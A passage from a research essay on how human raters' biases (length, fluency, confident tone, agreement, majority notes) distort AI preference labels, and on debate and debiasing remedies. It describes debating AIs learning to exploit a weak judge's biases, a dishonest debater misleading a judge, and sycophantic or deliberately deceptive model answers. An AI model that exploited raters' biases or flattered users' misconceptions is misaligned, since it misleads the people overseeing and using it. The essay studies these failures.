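2. They ask Cliff whether to mark various questions drawn from μ, to check that he doesn't mark too many. They reset him after each one so that his answers can't depend on earlier questions.
3. Alice and Bob then hold the debate, and Bob can replace the human answer to any question that Cliff marks.

Cliff would need to work out in advance which human answers to distrust, which could be very hard. Real debaters also have limited ability, so the method might protect only against errors they can describe efficiently.

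### How large the error allowance should be

In a comment on Irving's post, Wei Dai, a cryptographer who has long written about AI safety, asked how anyone would decide what ε should be. For many of the questions that matter, there are no true answers to compare human answers with. Irving's protocol therefore has the same transfer problem as correcting labels. Developers have to know how often people are wrong to use the protocol, just as they have to know the size of the bias to correct labels.

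Dai also asked which questions have arguments that could survive Bob's marks, and gave a discouraging example. In a debate about whether a particular computer program ever stops running, the relevant programs are a tiny fraction of all programs, so Bob could mark every relevant question and still stay within his limit.

Irving suggested two ways to set ε. In some cases, larger teams with more expertise and time will give more accurate answers, and comparing these with ordinary answers would give some idea of the error rate if μ is known. Otherwise, developers could raise ε until the debates stop producing useful work in a given field, then lower it a little, though Irving conceded that this option "isn't amazing".

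The first option would miss errors that experts share with everyone else. The second makes ε depend on how much error developers can tolerate. If people are wrong on 5% of questions but debates become useless when ε is above 2%, developers would settle on about 2% and the guarantee would not apply. Irving's reply did not address the example of the program that may never stop.

### Strong and weak judges

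Debate could even make a bias worse. Irving and Askell describe debate as amplifying whatever the judge brings to it. A strong judge can follow arguments they could not have invented and will set a bias aside once it is pointed out, but a weak judge welcomes misleading evidence that supports an existing belief and rejects explanations of what is wrong with it. The winning strategy with a weak judge is therefore to exploit the bias, and training would teach the AI to do so.

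They infer that debate may remove errors for judges above some threshold of ability and add errors for judges below it, but they call this only an intuition. The effect could be unclear across a wide range of ability, or the threshold could vary so much between questions that even strong judges fall below it on many of them. This could obviously happen on counterintuitive questions. Irving and colleagues had already asked whether any argument would persuade a rater who believes a false answer from the start.

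An early experiment in their 2018 paper, with an image-recognition program as the judge, shows both effects on a small scale. The program had to identify a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. With randomly chosen pixels, it was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest and a dishonest debater took turns choosing the pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. The dishonest debater succeeded mostly by passing other digits off as an 8 or a 9. The rules probably helped it, because debaters could reveal only pixels that contained ink, so the honest debater could not disprove an 8 by pointing to a blank spot where an 8 has a line.

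### Assisted judgments have biases too

People who prefer to estimate and correct biases can reply that a rater who has heard a debate still has a rater's biases. RogerDearnaley, a commenter on Irving's post, argued that human error has a structure that researchers should model and compensate for. For example, manipulation can push people in a predictable direction. A bound on the number of errors does not capture this structure.

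A debate may also introduce new cues, such as which side spoke last or sounded more certain. Even if it raises q, it may leave g unchanged, as learning more about the subject can. The developer would then still need a way to keep the bias out of the reward model.

Bowkis and colleagues accept part of this objection. When a debate breaks a hard question into smaller ones, some of those will still be matters of judgment on which experts disagree. They think breaking up the question is still useful if each part is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but they regard it as an open question how often that is true in AI safety research.

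Bowkis and colleagues also warn that raters could judge every part correctly and combine the parts badly. Ten studies might all find an AI system safe, each with a 10% chance of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. If they all rely on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, that chance is about 10%. The researchers conclude that existing debate methods cannot satisfactorily handle related errors, so someone would have to model how the errors are related.

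Buhl and colleagues suggest combining help with knowledge of people's biases by letting debaters block the types of claim that people tend to get wrong. Developers would then use what they know about a bias to choose which questions to ask, rather than to correct the answers. They would need to know that people misjudge base rates, for example, but not by how much. Biases that nobody has noticed would still affect the answers.

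## Which cues still sway raters when they point to the wrong answer

Developers need to know what misleads people before they can block the claims people tend to misjudge, correct the labels, or decide to leave the labels alone. Many experiments on misleading cues use AI judges because they are cheap to run, but a model's bias toward long answers doesn't show that people share it. Experiments on people differ in design, and only some put the cue on the wrong answer.

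### Length

In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked 51 practising attorneys with 3 to 35 years of experience to compare documents for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting questions for a first client interview. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote all the documents and was told to produce excellent, good or intermediate work. The instructions set the level for six qualities at once, including depth of analysis, precision and completeness.

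The attorneys preferred the higher-level document in 66.9% of 1,530 comparisons. That document was also the longer one in 99.3% of them, so the result can't show whether the attorneys were responding to quality or to length. The size of the length gap didn't clearly matter. The attorneys chose the higher-level document 64% of the time in the quarter of pairs with the smallest gaps and 66% of the time in the quarter with the largest, where the gap was 962 words or more.

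To reverse the lengths, the researchers kept each excellent document and had Claude write a longer version of the weaker one. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one had 700, the new version had about 1,300, so the gap stayed the same size but changed direction. Twelve of the attorneys then made 300 judgments of pairs they had already seen in their original form. They had chosen the excellent document 70.3% of the time when it was longer, but chose it 43.7% of the time when it was shorter. The rate fell from 74.4% to 42.8% against intermediate documents and from 64.2% to 45.0% against good ones.

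To estimate how much of the original preference came from length, Yang and colleagues assume that being longer helps the excellent document exactly as much as being shorter hurts it:

$$p_{\text{before}} = 0.5 + Q + L \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_{\text{after}} = 0.5 + Q - L$$

The excellent documents originally won 20.3 percentage points more often than chance. Half the drop of 26.7 points, or 13.3 points, is the part of that advantage that goes with length, and everything else makes up the remaining 7.0 points. Length therefore accounts for about 66% of the advantage (95% confidence interval about 44% to 94%).

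The estimate assumes that extra length helps the excellent document as much as lack of length hurts it. If extra length gained it only 10 points and lack of length cost it 16.7, the total drop would be the same, but length would explain about half of the original advantage. Reward models show a mild asymmetry of this kind on RM-Bench, where a favoured style lowers accuracy more when the wrong answer has it than it raises accuracy when the right answer does.

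Yang and colleagues are cautious about calling the effect a bias, because length and quality may be related in legal work. Good legal work often covers exceptions and competing interpretations, which take up space. Asking Claude for a longer intermediate document may also have improved it, since the added text can contain more analysis. If so, some of the attorneys who changed their minds were right to do so. The labels "excellent" and "intermediate" describe the instructions Claude received, so they are weaker evidence of quality than an answer key would be.

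If the intended levels count as correct, slightly fewer than half the choices were right, so length prevailed by a small margin. For 300 independent judgments, the margin of error would be about 6 percentage points, just small enough to exclude 50%. But only 12 people made these judgments, so the real margin is wider. The attorneys in the main study worked quickly, with a median of 1.9 minutes per comparison, and Yang and colleagues suggest that some of this speed may come from shortcuts such as favouring the longer document.

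Wu and Aji (2023), in *Style Over Substance*, used questions on which a wrong answer is easier to recognise. They had GPT-4 write 12 answers to each of 40 general questions, then checked and edited them. Some answers were correct and others had about three major errors, and both kinds included answers of about 50 and about 100 words. One of the bad answers to a question about stress recommends 10 cups of coffee a day and "Floga", a combination of flute-playing and yoga. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, 377 workers compared every pair of answers to the same question in both orders. Twenty people with master's degrees, whom Wu and Aji call experts, judged 200 of the comparisons.

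The results are Elo ratings, as used in chess. Elo is the Bradley-Terry model on a different scale, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. Crowd workers rated short correct answers at 970 and long answers with major errors at 1025, so the correct answer would win about 42% of direct comparisons, counting a tie as half a win. Experts rated them at 1029 and 892, so the correct answer would win about 69% of the time.

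These ratings also cover congruent pairs, in which the correct answer is the longer one, so q (the advantage of the right answer) and g (the effect of the cue) can be calculated for both groups. The table also includes the attorneys, counting the excellent document as correct.

| Raters | Correct when the right answer is longer | Correct when it is shorter | q | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attorneys | 70% | 44% | 0.30 | 0.56 |
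| Crowd workers | 71% | 42% | 0.28 | 0.60 |
| Experts | 87% | 69% | 1.34 | 0.56 |

Length had about the same effect on all three groups. It swayed the experts almost as much as the crowd, but the experts did better because they were better at telling right answers from wrong ones. The close match between the three values of g is partly luck, though. The documents and the differences in length were not comparable, and the experts' ratings rest on only about 33 comparisons for each version.

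Crowd workers favored long answers with errors over short correct ones even when judging accuracy alone, so the extra helpfulness of a long answer doesn't excuse their preference. Wu and Aji found this in a second round in which people judged accuracy, helpfulness and language separately. On accuracy, crowd workers rated short correct answers at 963 and long answers with about three minor errors at 1036, which means the long, wrong answer would win about 60% of the time.

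Both short and long answers can mislead raters more than medium-length ones. In *Not Too Short, Not Too Long* (2026), participants evaluated single AI responses of three lengths. When the AI was wrong, they had an estimated 54% chance of responding correctly to a medium-length response, compared with 25% for a short one and 31% for a long one. A short response may give people too little to check, and a long one may make the mistake harder to find. A fixed penalty for each extra word would not account for this pattern.

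Length also had almost no effect in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023), where raters chose the longer of two AI answers 52% of the time. The raters could see a reference answer, which may have left them less reason to judge by appearance. However, the 52% covers all kinds of pairs, so if the shorter answers happened to be better, raters could have had a preference for length that this figure doesn't show.

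*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports that incorrect responses tend to be longer than correct ones across nearly all the models it examines. Hard questions probably explain part of this, since they lead to both long answers and wrong ones. The difference may therefore be smaller when raters compare two attempts at the same question. Even so, ordinary training data is likely to include pairs in which the longer answer is wrong, even if no one deliberately created them.

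### Fluent answers with factual errors

Wu and Aji also had GPT-4 write correct answers in the style of someone learning English. Crowd workers rated correct answers with grammatical mistakes at 1015 and fluent answers with major factual errors at 1025, which means the fluent wrong answer would win about 51% of the time. Experts rated the correct answers at 1108 and the wrong ones at 892, which means the correct answer would win about 78% of the time.

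When both answers were fluent, crowd workers chose the correct answer over one with major factual errors about 59% of the time. This fell to 49% when only the wrong answer was fluent, so the bias toward fluency persists and nearly cancels the advantage of being right. No version had both major factual errors and bad grammar, so the full set of matched pairs is missing.

The effect is large enough to matter mainly because the crowd workers noticed so few errors. A correct answer would beat one with a single minor error, typically an invented name or a wrong number, only about 52% of the time. Even when asked about accuracy alone, the workers rated short correct answers at 963 and short answers with major errors at 955, so either would win about half the time. Wu and Aji conclude that people generally don't check facts thoroughly unless an error is glaring.

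Raters who notice an error may still give it little weight. In *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers score the overall quality of AI responses from 1 to 5, and another group mark which of ten types of error each response contained. Refusals to answer lowered the quality score most. Factual errors and misstatements of what the prompt said lowered it much less.

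The same study shows how an overall impression can affect a judgment of fact. The researchers included obviously irrelevant responses, which an AI had written for a different prompt. Irrelevance doesn't make a statement false, and the instructions told workers to judge truth regardless of the request, but workers still marked factual errors in these responses more often. If a bad impression leads people to find errors that aren't there, they may also miss real errors in a response that makes a good impression.

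### Confident tone

Hosking and colleagues tested this with tone. They had five AI models summarise news articles, describe products and answer how-to questions. Hidden instructions told the models to respond "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively", to be cautious and uncertain, or to use simple or complex language. A fifth condition had no such instruction. Crowd workers marked the errors, and the researchers annotated a sample themselves to estimate the true rate. These are the results for factual errors, without the responses in which the AI refused to answer:

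| Tone | Responses in which workers marked a factual error | Responses in which the researchers found one |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Assertive | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The workers got the order backwards, marking the fewest errors in the assertive responses, where the researchers found the most. If every error they marked was real, they caught about 57% of the errors in cautious responses, 21% in responses with no instruction and 9% in assertive ones, even though they had been told to check facts on Wikipedia or Google.

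Besides differing in tone, the cautious responses tended to be shorter, so they contained fewer statements that could be false. A worker might find one false statement among three more easily than one among ten. The rates in the last column are also rough, because the researchers' sample included only about 60 responses for each tone. The workers' own rates come from more responses.

Complex language didn't have the same effect. Workers marked errors in 5.1% of the simply worded responses and 4.4% of the complex ones. This small difference was in the same direction as the researchers' figures, which were 25.0% and 18.6%. Complex language therefore seems to be less of a problem than a confident manner, at least when people are looking for factual errors.

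This experiment falls short of a test on incongruent pairs because workers saw two responses side by side but marked errors in each instead of choosing between them. Someone who misses an error in one response may still prefer the other for a different reason. Perceived assertiveness correlated with overall quality at 0.68, but good answers may sound more confident because they are good. To find g for tone, researchers would need matched pairs that differ in confidence but not in factual content.

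### Agreement with the user

A preference for agreement is harder to classify as a bias than a preference for confidence, because the user is often right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) therefore used 266 misconceptions, such as the idea that eating carrots improves night vision. In each prompt, a user states a misconception and asks for a comment. One answer explains why the user is wrong, and the other agrees and argues for the false belief. Five crowd workers judged each pair without internet access.

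Sharma and colleagues made the false answers unusually persuasive. They told an AI model to deceive people subtly, generated 4,096 attempts for each misconception and kept the one a reward model scored highest. They did not select the truthful answers this way. People still tended to prefer the truth, though less reliably when the misconceptions were more difficult. The researchers conclude that feedback from non-experts may not be enough to eliminate sycophancy.

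The workers therefore didn't favor the false answers overall. It is less clear whether agreement with the user had any effect, because the experiment included no matched pairs in which the user was right. The workers were judging someone else's conversation, so their own pride wasn't at stake. They could have chosen a false answer because it was well argued or because they shared the misconception. The results may reflect familiar false beliefs more than flattery, and in that respect the experiment resembles the bat-and-ball problem.

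The measure of difficulty is also open to question. Sharma and colleagues sorted the misconceptions into eight groups by the probability that Claude 2 assigned to each being true. The most difficult group includes "vegan diets can prevent chronic disease", which a reasonable rater might defend. The researchers acknowledge that some of their misconceptions may be true. Those are probably among the difficult items, since a capable model should assign a high probability to a true statement. Errors in the answer key could therefore explain some of the decline in accuracy.

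To see what people reward in ordinary comparisons, the researchers also analysed 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF, a dataset of human preferences that Anthropic collected. They had GPT-4 describe how the two responses in each pair differed on 23 features, then used a regression to relate those features to people's choices. Other things being equal, people favoured responses that matched the user's beliefs, but also truthful ones. No feature changed a response's chance of being chosen by more than about 6%.

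That regression doesn't distinguish agreement with a correct user from agreement with a mistaken one. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) separated the two in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. They used an AI grader to assess the user's claims, and each response's agreement with them, in three sets of human choices: Chatbot Arena, HH-RLHF and Community Alignment, which has annotators from five countries. People preferred the more agreeable response more often than the less agreeable one, by 1.5 percentage points in Community Alignment, 8.6 among Chatbot Arena's voters and 10.6 among the HH-RLHF workers.

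The most informative pairs are those in which only one response made a mistake. In some, one response let a claim pass that it should have challenged, so agreement favoured the wrong choice. In others, one response strongly challenged a valid claim, so agreement favoured the right choice. The published percentages make it possible to calculate how often people chose correctly in each case, and from that q and g:

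| Dataset | Correct when agreement was right | Correct when agreement was wrong | q | g |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 74% | 45% | 0.42 | 0.63 |
| HH-RLHF | 59% | 42% | 0.02 | 0.34 |
| Community Alignment | 61% | 50% | 0.21 | 0.23 |

In two of the three datasets, people chose the response with unwarranted agreement slightly more often than the better one. Bhattacharjee and colleagues stress that the effect is small, a net difference of 2.0 percentage points in Chatbot Arena and 2.3 in HH-RLHF. But those figures cover all pairs, and in at least 80% of pairs both responses agreed inappropriately or neither did, so those pairs can't show a preference either way.

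The values of g in the table are rough. The two columns come from different prompts instead of matched pairs, and the responses also differed in length, style and general competence. Grading errors may also affect the values. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared three AI graders, any two agreed on whether a response was inappropriately agreeable only 71% to 78% of the time. Random grading errors would push the percentages towards 50%, while errors in one direction could create a false pattern.

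Differences between the datasets suggest that the rater's role matters. Chatbot Arena's voters wrote their own prompts, so they were often judging responses to their own claims. HH-RLHF's workers were instructed to choose as if they had written the requests. On mistaken claims about morality or personal relationships, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable response by 23.4 percentage points, while Community Alignment's annotators preferred the less agreeable one by 2.3 points. The workers in Sharma and colleagues' experiment had even less at stake than Community Alignment's annotators, so the experiment's results may understate how strongly people react to hearing that they are wrong.

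Users also differ. Chatbot Arena's voters leaned slightly towards the less agreeable response, by 3.5 points, when the user had made a false claim but seemed open to disagreement. A single g for agreement would therefore be too large for some conversations and too small for others. Bhattacharjee and colleagues recommend checking a dataset's balance of valid and invalid claims before training on it, since people who rightly prefer agreement with valid claims could still teach an AI to agree in general.

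### What other people think, and other extra information

Koo and colleagues tested whether raters would follow a made-up majority opinion. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk saw a question, a reference answer and two AI answers, with a note such as "85% of people believe that System A is better." They saw each pair twice, and the note supported a different answer each time. The researchers counted raters as swayed only if they followed the note both times, which people with a firm view of which answer was better would never do.

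Guessing can't produce a high score on this measure. A rater who ignores the note and chooses the first answer with probability p on each occasion has a p(1 − p) chance of matching the note both times, which is never more than 25%. The raters matched it both times on 47% of pairs.

The note must therefore have had a substantial effect. Between two equally good answers, a rater who follows the note 69% of the time will follow it twice in a row about 47% of the time. That corresponds to a g of 0.78. If one answer is better, the note has to overcome a larger difference on one of the two occasions, so g would have to be higher. The calculation assumes that all raters respond to the note the same way.

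Koo and colleagues moved a note claiming majority support from one answer to the other. They didn't compare the note with an answer key, but if one answer is worse, the note must support it in one of the two positions, and a rater who follows the note both times must choose the worse answer once. The bias therefore persists when the majority is wrong. Whether it determines a rater's choice depends on how different the answers are. One question was whether Queen Elizabeth I read the works of Jean-Paul Sartre, who was born about 300 years after she died. One answer said no and gave the dates, while the other said there was no evidence she had. The note supported the second, and following it would have done little harm. Raters may have resisted more when one answer was plainly wrong.

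Even meaningless information had some effect. When the note said something like "System B likes to eat apples and oranges", raters chose the answer it mentioned both times on 35% of pairs, again more than guessing would allow. The same calculation gives a g of at least 0.37. Perhaps the raters assumed the researchers had included the sentence for a reason. Ordinary rating interfaces don't print such notes, but they can contain other hints. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), for example, annotators left more of an AI's wrong labels in place when rejecting a label meant supplying the right one.

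The evidence that answer order sways raters is weaker. Koo and colleagues' raters chose the same position both times on 20% of pairs, counting only the position with the higher rate. Random choices would produce 25%, so inconsistency could explain the result. Wu and Aji describe their crowd workers as almost unbiased about order in one part of their paper and as favouring the first answer in another, while their experts leaned towards the second answer. Arena's finding that its voters favour the answer on the left is better evidence that people can have this bias. Order bias is also the easiest to neutralise, because placing answers at random puts the right one on each side equally often.

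None of these experiments varied authority by itself. Some of Wu and Aji's wrong answers mention an expert, such as a Dr. Monty Farquhar who gives seminars on stress relief, but the study had no matching versions without the expert. A proper test would add an invented citation or credential to both wrong and right answers, without adding any facts.

### The cues compared

The table shows how people responded to each cue when it pointed to the wrong answer. "Unknown" means the experiment's design can't settle the question.

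| Cue and raters | Tested on incongruent pairs? | Did the bias persist? | Did it prevail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length, attorneys | Yes, if the intended quality level counts as correct | Yes | Narrowly, with 44% correct and a wide margin of error |
| Length, crowd workers | Yes | Yes | Yes, with 42% correct |
| Length, experts | Yes | Yes | No, with 69% correct |
| Fluent language, crowd workers | Yes, but with one version missing | Yes | About even, with 49% correct |
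| Confident tone | No, workers only marked errors | Unknown for choices, but workers missed more errors | Unknown |
| Complex language | No, workers only marked errors | Unknown for choices | Unknown |
| Agreement with a user's misconception | Yes, but with no congruent pairs | Unknown | No, on average |
| Agreement in ordinary preference data | Yes, according to an AI grader | Probably | Slightly, in two of three datasets |
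| A majority's supposed opinion | Yes, by moving the note, but with no answer key | Yes | Unknown |
| Irrelevant detail | Yes, by moving the note, but with no answer key | Yes | Unknown |
| Order | Yes, by swapping the answers, but with no answer key | Unclear | Unknown |
| Authority | No | Unknown | Unknown |

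## Whether effort, money, practice and expertise remove the bias

If length, fluency and agreement with the user sway only careless raters, developers can remove the bias by getting them to take more care. The effect of the cue, g, should then fall towards zero when raters slow down, have money at stake or know the subject. Psychologists have tested all of these remedies on the bat-and-ball problem, where the intuitive answer is 10 cents and the correct answer is 5 cents.

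### Warnings and hints

Frederick, whose 2005 paper made the puzzle famous, returned to it in 2023 with Andrew Meyer, a marketing researcher, in 59 studies with 72,310 participants. According to their abstract, quoted in *Where the lizardmen meet the field of dreams* (2023), participants often kept the wrong intuitive answer despite any further reflection the researchers could prompt.

Subtraction is enough to show that the intuitive answer is wrong, since a 10-cent ball and a one-dollar bat differ by 90 cents, not by a dollar. Meyer and Frederick tried to prompt people to make this check by warning them. *New results on the bat-and-ball problem* (2023), which quotes their paper at length, describes five of these studies, with 3,219 participants. A simple warning that many people miss the problem raised the share of correct answers from 13% to 23%. With other wordings and participants, the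 change ranged from a drop of 9 percentage points to a gain of 17.

People slowed down when they saw a warning. *A Bat and Ball made me Sad*, an online discussion of the paper, gives figures for two samples. In one, response times rose from 21 to 37 seconds and accuracy rose from 43% to 52%. Among Amazon Mechanical Turk workers, response times rose from 22 to 33 seconds, but accuracy fell from 34% to 25%. In an interview for CUHK Business School's *The perks of having second thoughts*, Meyer says that time pressure greatly reduces success on the puzzle, while encouraging people to take extra time has little effect. Developers should therefore avoid rushing raters, but urging unhurried raters to take longer is unlikely to remove their remaining errors.

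The researchers then told people that 10 cents was not the answer. Across eight experiments with 7,766 participants, this hint raised the share of correct answers by 16 to 23 percentage points. Meyer and Frederick call people who correct themselves after the hint "careless" and those who still fail "hopeless". *The Bat And Ball Problem 20 Years Later* reports that nearly half of the online participants were "hopeless". If 30% of people solve the puzzle unaided and another 20% solve it after the hint, carelessness explains only two-sevenths of the original errors.

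Most people still got the bat-and-ball problem wrong when the right answer was suggested to them. In this version, the bat and ball cost 110 dollars together and the bat costs 100 dollars more than the ball, so the ball costs 5 dollars. *The Bat the Ball and the Hopeless* reports that only 31% of 2,002 people answered correctly when the problem included the sentence "Before responding, consider whether the answer could be $5." A prompt to consider 10 dollars raised accuracy from 13% to 19%, so part of the benefit may come from any prompt to think again. When the researchers told another 1,001 people that the answer was 5 dollars and asked them to type the number 5, 23% typed something else.

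Lack of effort may not explain the wrong answers, even though people earned nothing for being right and had to answer the survey to reach a web page they wanted to see. A commenter who appears to be one of the paper's authors replied that 80% of the wrong answers to the last version were "10". Getting 10 requires a subtraction, which is more work than copying the 5. Some people may have suspected a trick.

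Carelessness is an even less convincing explanation for the answers of a group of Yale undergraduates. Of the 22 who made the usual mistake, 16 chose 2 dollars if their answer was right over 1 dollar for certain. That is a good bet only for someone who thinks the answer is more likely right than wrong.

### Money

Enke, Gneezy and colleagues, in *Cognitive Biases*, tested whether people do better when a lot of money is at stake. They recruited 1,236 university students in Nairobi. Each student first answered two questions for no bonus, then two questions on a different bias for a bonus of $1.30 or $130. The larger bonus was more than the median student's monthly income. No student used all of the 100 minutes allowed.

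The questions covered four biases. Two questions were the bat-and-ball problem and a puzzle about how long 10 nurses need to measure the blood pressure of 10 patients, both from Frederick's reflection test. Others asked how likely a woman is to have breast cancer after a positive mammogram, given that only 1% of women screened have it. A third kind asked which of four cards a person must turn over to find out whether somebody is lying about a rule. The mammogram and card problems each had an abstract version and a more intuitive one, such as checking who in a bar is under age.

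| Task | Correct with the small bonus | Correct with the large bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Reflection test | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, abstract | 11% | 8% |
| Base rates, intuitive | 25% | 33% |
| Card problem, abstract | 19% | 14% |
| Card problem, intuitive | 59% | 62% |

Students spent 39% longer on the questions when they could earn the large bonus, but their accuracy improved significantly only on the reflection test. The 95% confidence intervals exclude gains of more than 3 or 4 percentage points on the abstract problems, but do not exclude gains of 14 to 18 points on the intuitive versions.

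The remaining bias was anchoring, the tendency to base an estimate on an irrelevant number. The last digit of a student's phone number determined whether the student first saw a number around 20 or one around 80. The student then estimated a quantity, such as how many minutes light takes to travel from the Sun to Jupiter. Because chance determined which number students saw, the difference in their estimates measures the effect of the cue itself, as g does for preference pairs. Students offered the large bonus relied on the irrelevant number about as much as those offered the small one. Each extra unit in that number raised estimates by 0.51 with the large bonus and 0.49 with the small one, and the margin of error on the difference was about 0.16.

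Enke and colleagues also asked 68 economists and economics students to predict the results. On average, they expected a small bonus to improve performance by 25% and the large one to improve it by a further 25%. Developers who expect higher pay to remove a bias may be making the same mistake.

The study provides little evidence on how a small bonus compares with none, because the unpaid questions always came first. It does suggest that lack of effort is rarely what limits people. Within each group, spending an extra minute on a problem was associated with only about a one percentage point higher chance of solving it. Enke and colleagues think people mostly lacked "the right way of looking at the problem". *Slower is not always better* likewise argues from response times that reluctance to think hard plays only a limited role in errors on the reflection test.

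### Practice and feedback

People who rate AI answers for a living make thousands of comparisons, so they might learn to avoid a mistake that beginners make. Raoelison and De Neys (2019), in *Do we de-bias ourselves?*, gave 62 people 50 versions of the bat-and-ball problem in about an hour. In one version, a building had 340 dogs and cats, with 300 more dogs than cats. Participants saw four possible numbers of cats, including the right answer (20) and the intuitive one (40).

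Participants answered each problem twice. They had five seconds to give the first answer while also trying to remember a pattern of crosses, which left them little chance to work anything out. They could then take as long as they liked over the final answer. The researchers mixed in 50 control problems that stated the number of dogs directly, so the intuitive answer was correct.

Thirty-eight people (61%) gave mostly wrong answers throughout, even with unlimited time. Fourteen (23%) solved the first problem and generally kept getting them right. The other 10 (16%) started out wrong and then worked out the method, always before the 20th problem. People's final answers to the control problems were right 99% of the time, so boredom doesn't explain the failures. Successful participants usually got later problems right in their first five-second answer once they had seen how to solve one or two.

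Telling people whether they were right didn't help much either. Janssen, Raoelison and De Neys (2020), in *You're wrong!*, gave people 15 standard and 15 control problems in three blocks, with feedback in the middle block. On average, feedback had no significant effect beyond repetition. Raoelison, Janssen and De Neys, in *Repeated practice and feedback have minimal impact on the bat-and-ball problem*, note that people did register negative feedback, since they spent longer on the problems after receiving it. One study had only 50 people and the other 80, so they could have missed a small benefit.

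A few participants improved consistently. Before any feedback, they had been slower on the deceptive problems than on the control problems, which suggests they sensed something was wrong. They also spent more time thinking after learning of a mistake. Most raters get even less help than these participants, because nobody tells them whether the answer they chose was true.

### Explaining the solution

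Explaining the problem worked far better. In *From bias to sound intuiting* (Boissin, Caparos and colleagues, 2021), people tried the puzzle, then read a few sentences explaining that many people answer 10 cents, why that answer is wrong, and why 5 cents is right. In a preliminary study with 104 people, 21% solved the original puzzle, and 68% solved a similar one after reading the explanation.

The main studies compared people who received explanations with people who tried the same problems without them. As in the earlier experiment on practice, everyone gave a quick first answer while remembering a pattern, and then a considered one. This time the time limit was eight seconds and people typed their answers. The researchers excluded anyone who already knew the original puzzle and its solution.

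| Study and group | People | First answers correct, before and after | Final answers correct, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1, explanation | 39 | 11% → 41% | 14% → 48% |
| Study 1, no explanation | 45 | 12% → 23% | 17% → 27% |
| Study 2, explanation | 47 | 8% → 54% | 15% → 63% |
| Study 2, no explanation | 43 | 5% → 11% | 6% → 12% |

The second study used three explained problems instead of two, which may be why its gains were larger. In both studies, most people who learned the method soon answered correctly within eight seconds, without having to correct a wrong first answer.

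Meyer doubts that quick correct answers in experiments with repeated problems are intuitions. He thinks people may be applying a method they have already learned. For someone rating AI answers, the distinction hardly matters as long as the quick judgment is right.

The explanations taught many people the method, not just to halve whatever number came to mind. Halving would have failed on the control problems, where accuracy stayed around 95%. Boissin and colleagues also tried problems with a bat and two balls, for which halving gives a wrong answer. The share of correct final answers to these rose from 15% to 42% after the explanations.

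The control problems also give an estimate of g. In the second study, people answered about 96% of control problems correctly, while the trained group's accuracy on the deceptive ones rose from 15% to 63%. That puts g at about 2.5 before the explanations and 1.4 after them. Both figures are rough because people typed their answers instead of choosing between two, and because log-odds change quickly near 100%. The drop of 1.1 is more reliable, since it would be the same for any constant accuracy on the control problems. Unlike the large bonus in the anchoring task, the explanations reduced the pull of the wrong answer, though they didn't remove it.

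The benefit lasted at least two months. Boissin and colleagues retested 34 of the 47 people who had received explanations in the second study. These people got 12% of final answers right before the training, 66% just after it and 52% two months later. A second round of explanations raised this to 75%. The people who returned had not done better than average at the start.

But people improved only on the type of problem they had seen explained. The training gave no extra benefit on other trick questions, such as what place a runner is in after overtaking the person in second place. In the second study, about a third of the trained participants still got the bat-and-ball problems wrong. A developer would therefore need to know about each kind of mistake in advance and explain it separately.

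### Expertise

Mathematical ability helps with the puzzle. Enke and colleagues cite Frederick's original results, in which students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology answered 73% of the reflection questions correctly, compared with 48% at Harvard and 19% at Toledo University. These figures don't show whether the higher-scoring students felt less pull towards the wrong answer or were better at finding the right one.

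For comparisons of AI answers, the evidence suggests that expertise mostly reduces errors without removing the bias. Length swayed Wu and Aji's experts about as much as it swayed crowd workers, although the experts chose correctly far more often. Practising attorneys were also strongly drawn to longer documents. Hiring experts should therefore reduce the number of wrong labels, but a reward model trained on their labels may still learn to favour length.

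### Three reasons why an error lasts

These results make more sense if people get the same question wrong for different reasons. Some don't notice anything wrong. In Nairobi, students' average confidence in their reflection-test answers was 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7, although only 39% of the answers were right. People who feel this sure have no reason to spend longer on the question, whatever the bonus. Prompting them to make a particular check or telling them their answer is wrong can help, but only if they can then find the right answer themselves, as the "careless" participants did after Meyer and Frederick's hint.

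Others suspect a mistake but don't know how to fix it. Frederick wrote in 2005 that "catching [the] error is tantamount to solving the problem", but *Cognitive reflection vs. calculation in decision making* questions this assumption because the puzzles also require numerical ability. The feedback experiments support these doubts, since people slowed down after learning that they were wrong but still couldn't solve the next problem. In Boissin and colleagues' second study, trained participants who still gave wrong first answers were much less confident in them than before, which suggests that they had learned to recognise a suspect answer but not to find the right one. An explanation of the method will help these people more than a warning or a bonus.

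A third group defends an answer it has already given. When Meyer and Frederick told people that a bat cost 100 dollars and a ball cost 10, hardly any thought the prices differed by 100. They asked other people to work out the two prices from the puzzle, and most answered 100 and 10. Three-quarters of those people then tried to justify the claim that the prices differed by 100 dollars. More time may only give them longer to defend their answer. A better remedy is to have people check the numbers before they commit to an answer, or to ask somebody who hasn't answered yet.

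### From solving puzzles to rating answers

Rating is in some ways easier than solving a puzzle. When one of two answers must be right, a rater comparing 10 cents with 5 cents only has to notice that 10 cents is wrong. Even the people Meyer and Frederick call hopeless, who lack the method for solving the puzzle, could then choose correctly.

Seeing the right answer is not enough to make people choose it. Raoelison and De Neys's participants had it on the screen for all 50 problems, yet most of them chose wrongly throughout. Nearly all their wrong final answers were the intuitive number, so the two other options hardly mattered and the task was close to a comparison of two bare answers.

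Unlike those bare numbers, an AI answer usually comes with reasons. A good answer to the bat-and-ball problem would look much like Boissin and colleagues' explanation, which helped most people. But the researchers presented that explanation as correct, with no argument against it. A rater sees two explanations, and the one for the wrong answer, 10 cents, may be just as fluent. The failure rates on the puzzle therefore probably overstate how often raters would choose wrongly when the right answer includes a check, though by an unknown amount.

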